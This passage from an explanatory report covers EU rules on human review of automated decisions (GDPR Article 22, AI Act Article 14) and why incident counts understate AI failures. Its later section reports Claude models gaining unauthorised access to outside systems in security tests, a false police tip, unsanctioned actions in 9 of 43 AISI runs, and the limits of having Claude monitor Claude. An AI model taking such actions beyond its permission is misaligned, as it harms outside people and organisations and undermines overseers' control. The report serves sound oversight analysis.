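
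Many chains fall outside Article 22. It protects individuals, so DBS's credit memos on large companies would mostly not qualify. A refusal to refund a €180 lamp probably doesn't affect the customer significantly enough either.

### What the law requires of human review

The EU's AI Act adds separate rules for the design of systems that it classifies as high-risk.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 |
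|---|---|---|
| Covers | Solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person | High-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants |
| Requires | A way for the person to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision | A design that lets people interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system |
| Point of human involvement | Usually after the decision | While the system is in use |
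| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to the dates in the last cell.

The Court reads Article 22 as a general ban on such decisions, not just a right to complain about them. The ban has exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards in the table apply to the contract and consent exceptions, and a law that authorises such decisions must include its own suitable safeguards. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and that a company can't avoid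 the article by adding a person who routinely applies the machine's output. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed widening the contract exception so that a company could rely on it even if a person could have made the decision.

Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee, in proportion to its risks, but it does not require a person to approve every output. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The provider must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance on a machine's output. A screen that shows a loan officer only a summary and an "approve" button would probably not meet this requirement.

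The two laws treat early steps in a chain differently. In the SCHUFA case, a preparatory score counted as a decision. The AI Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a later assessment, but not if they profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their finances or behaviour. A model that summarises loan applicants' finances is therefore unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

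Neither article specifies how many errors a reviewer has to catch, even though trained reviewers can miss many. A bank could give its officers the right documents, training and authority, and they could still approve a large share of the model's mistakes.

### What incidents leave uncounted

One well-documented incident is enough to prove that a failure is possible and to show how it happened. After the PocketOS case, a builder can look for tokens with too much access without waiting for further examples. But an incident doesn't show how often the failure occurs. Ten wrong refunds could come from 100 claims or from 100,000, and the repair may be the same in both cases, but the urgency is very different.

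The number of known incidents also depends on who searches for them and how. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The company first had an agent search about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did), and it found three incidents. The search missed a fourth, from January, because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Staff found those transcripts in August while preparing material for METR.

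Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Most of the transcripts probably came from systems that had no way to reach an outside network, so one in 120 million runs is not a sound estimate of how often such incidents happen. Because the reviewer was also Claude, it may have overlooked behaviour that another Claude model had considered acceptable.

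Anthropic published this result on 9 September, seven weeks after the false police tip, which was still undiscovered. The search may not have covered that test, or the tip may have been considered too minor to report.

Published incidents also over-represent failures that are easy to notice. People notice a missing database within hours, but a person refused a loan because of a bad summary may never learn that the summary existed. Companies differ in how much they disclose, so a long list of incidents from Anthropic doesn't mean its models misbehave more than those of a company that publishes nothing.

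Repeated tests can give an incident rate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36%). The testers had asked the model to break into something, so a refund chain running the same model could have a very different rate.
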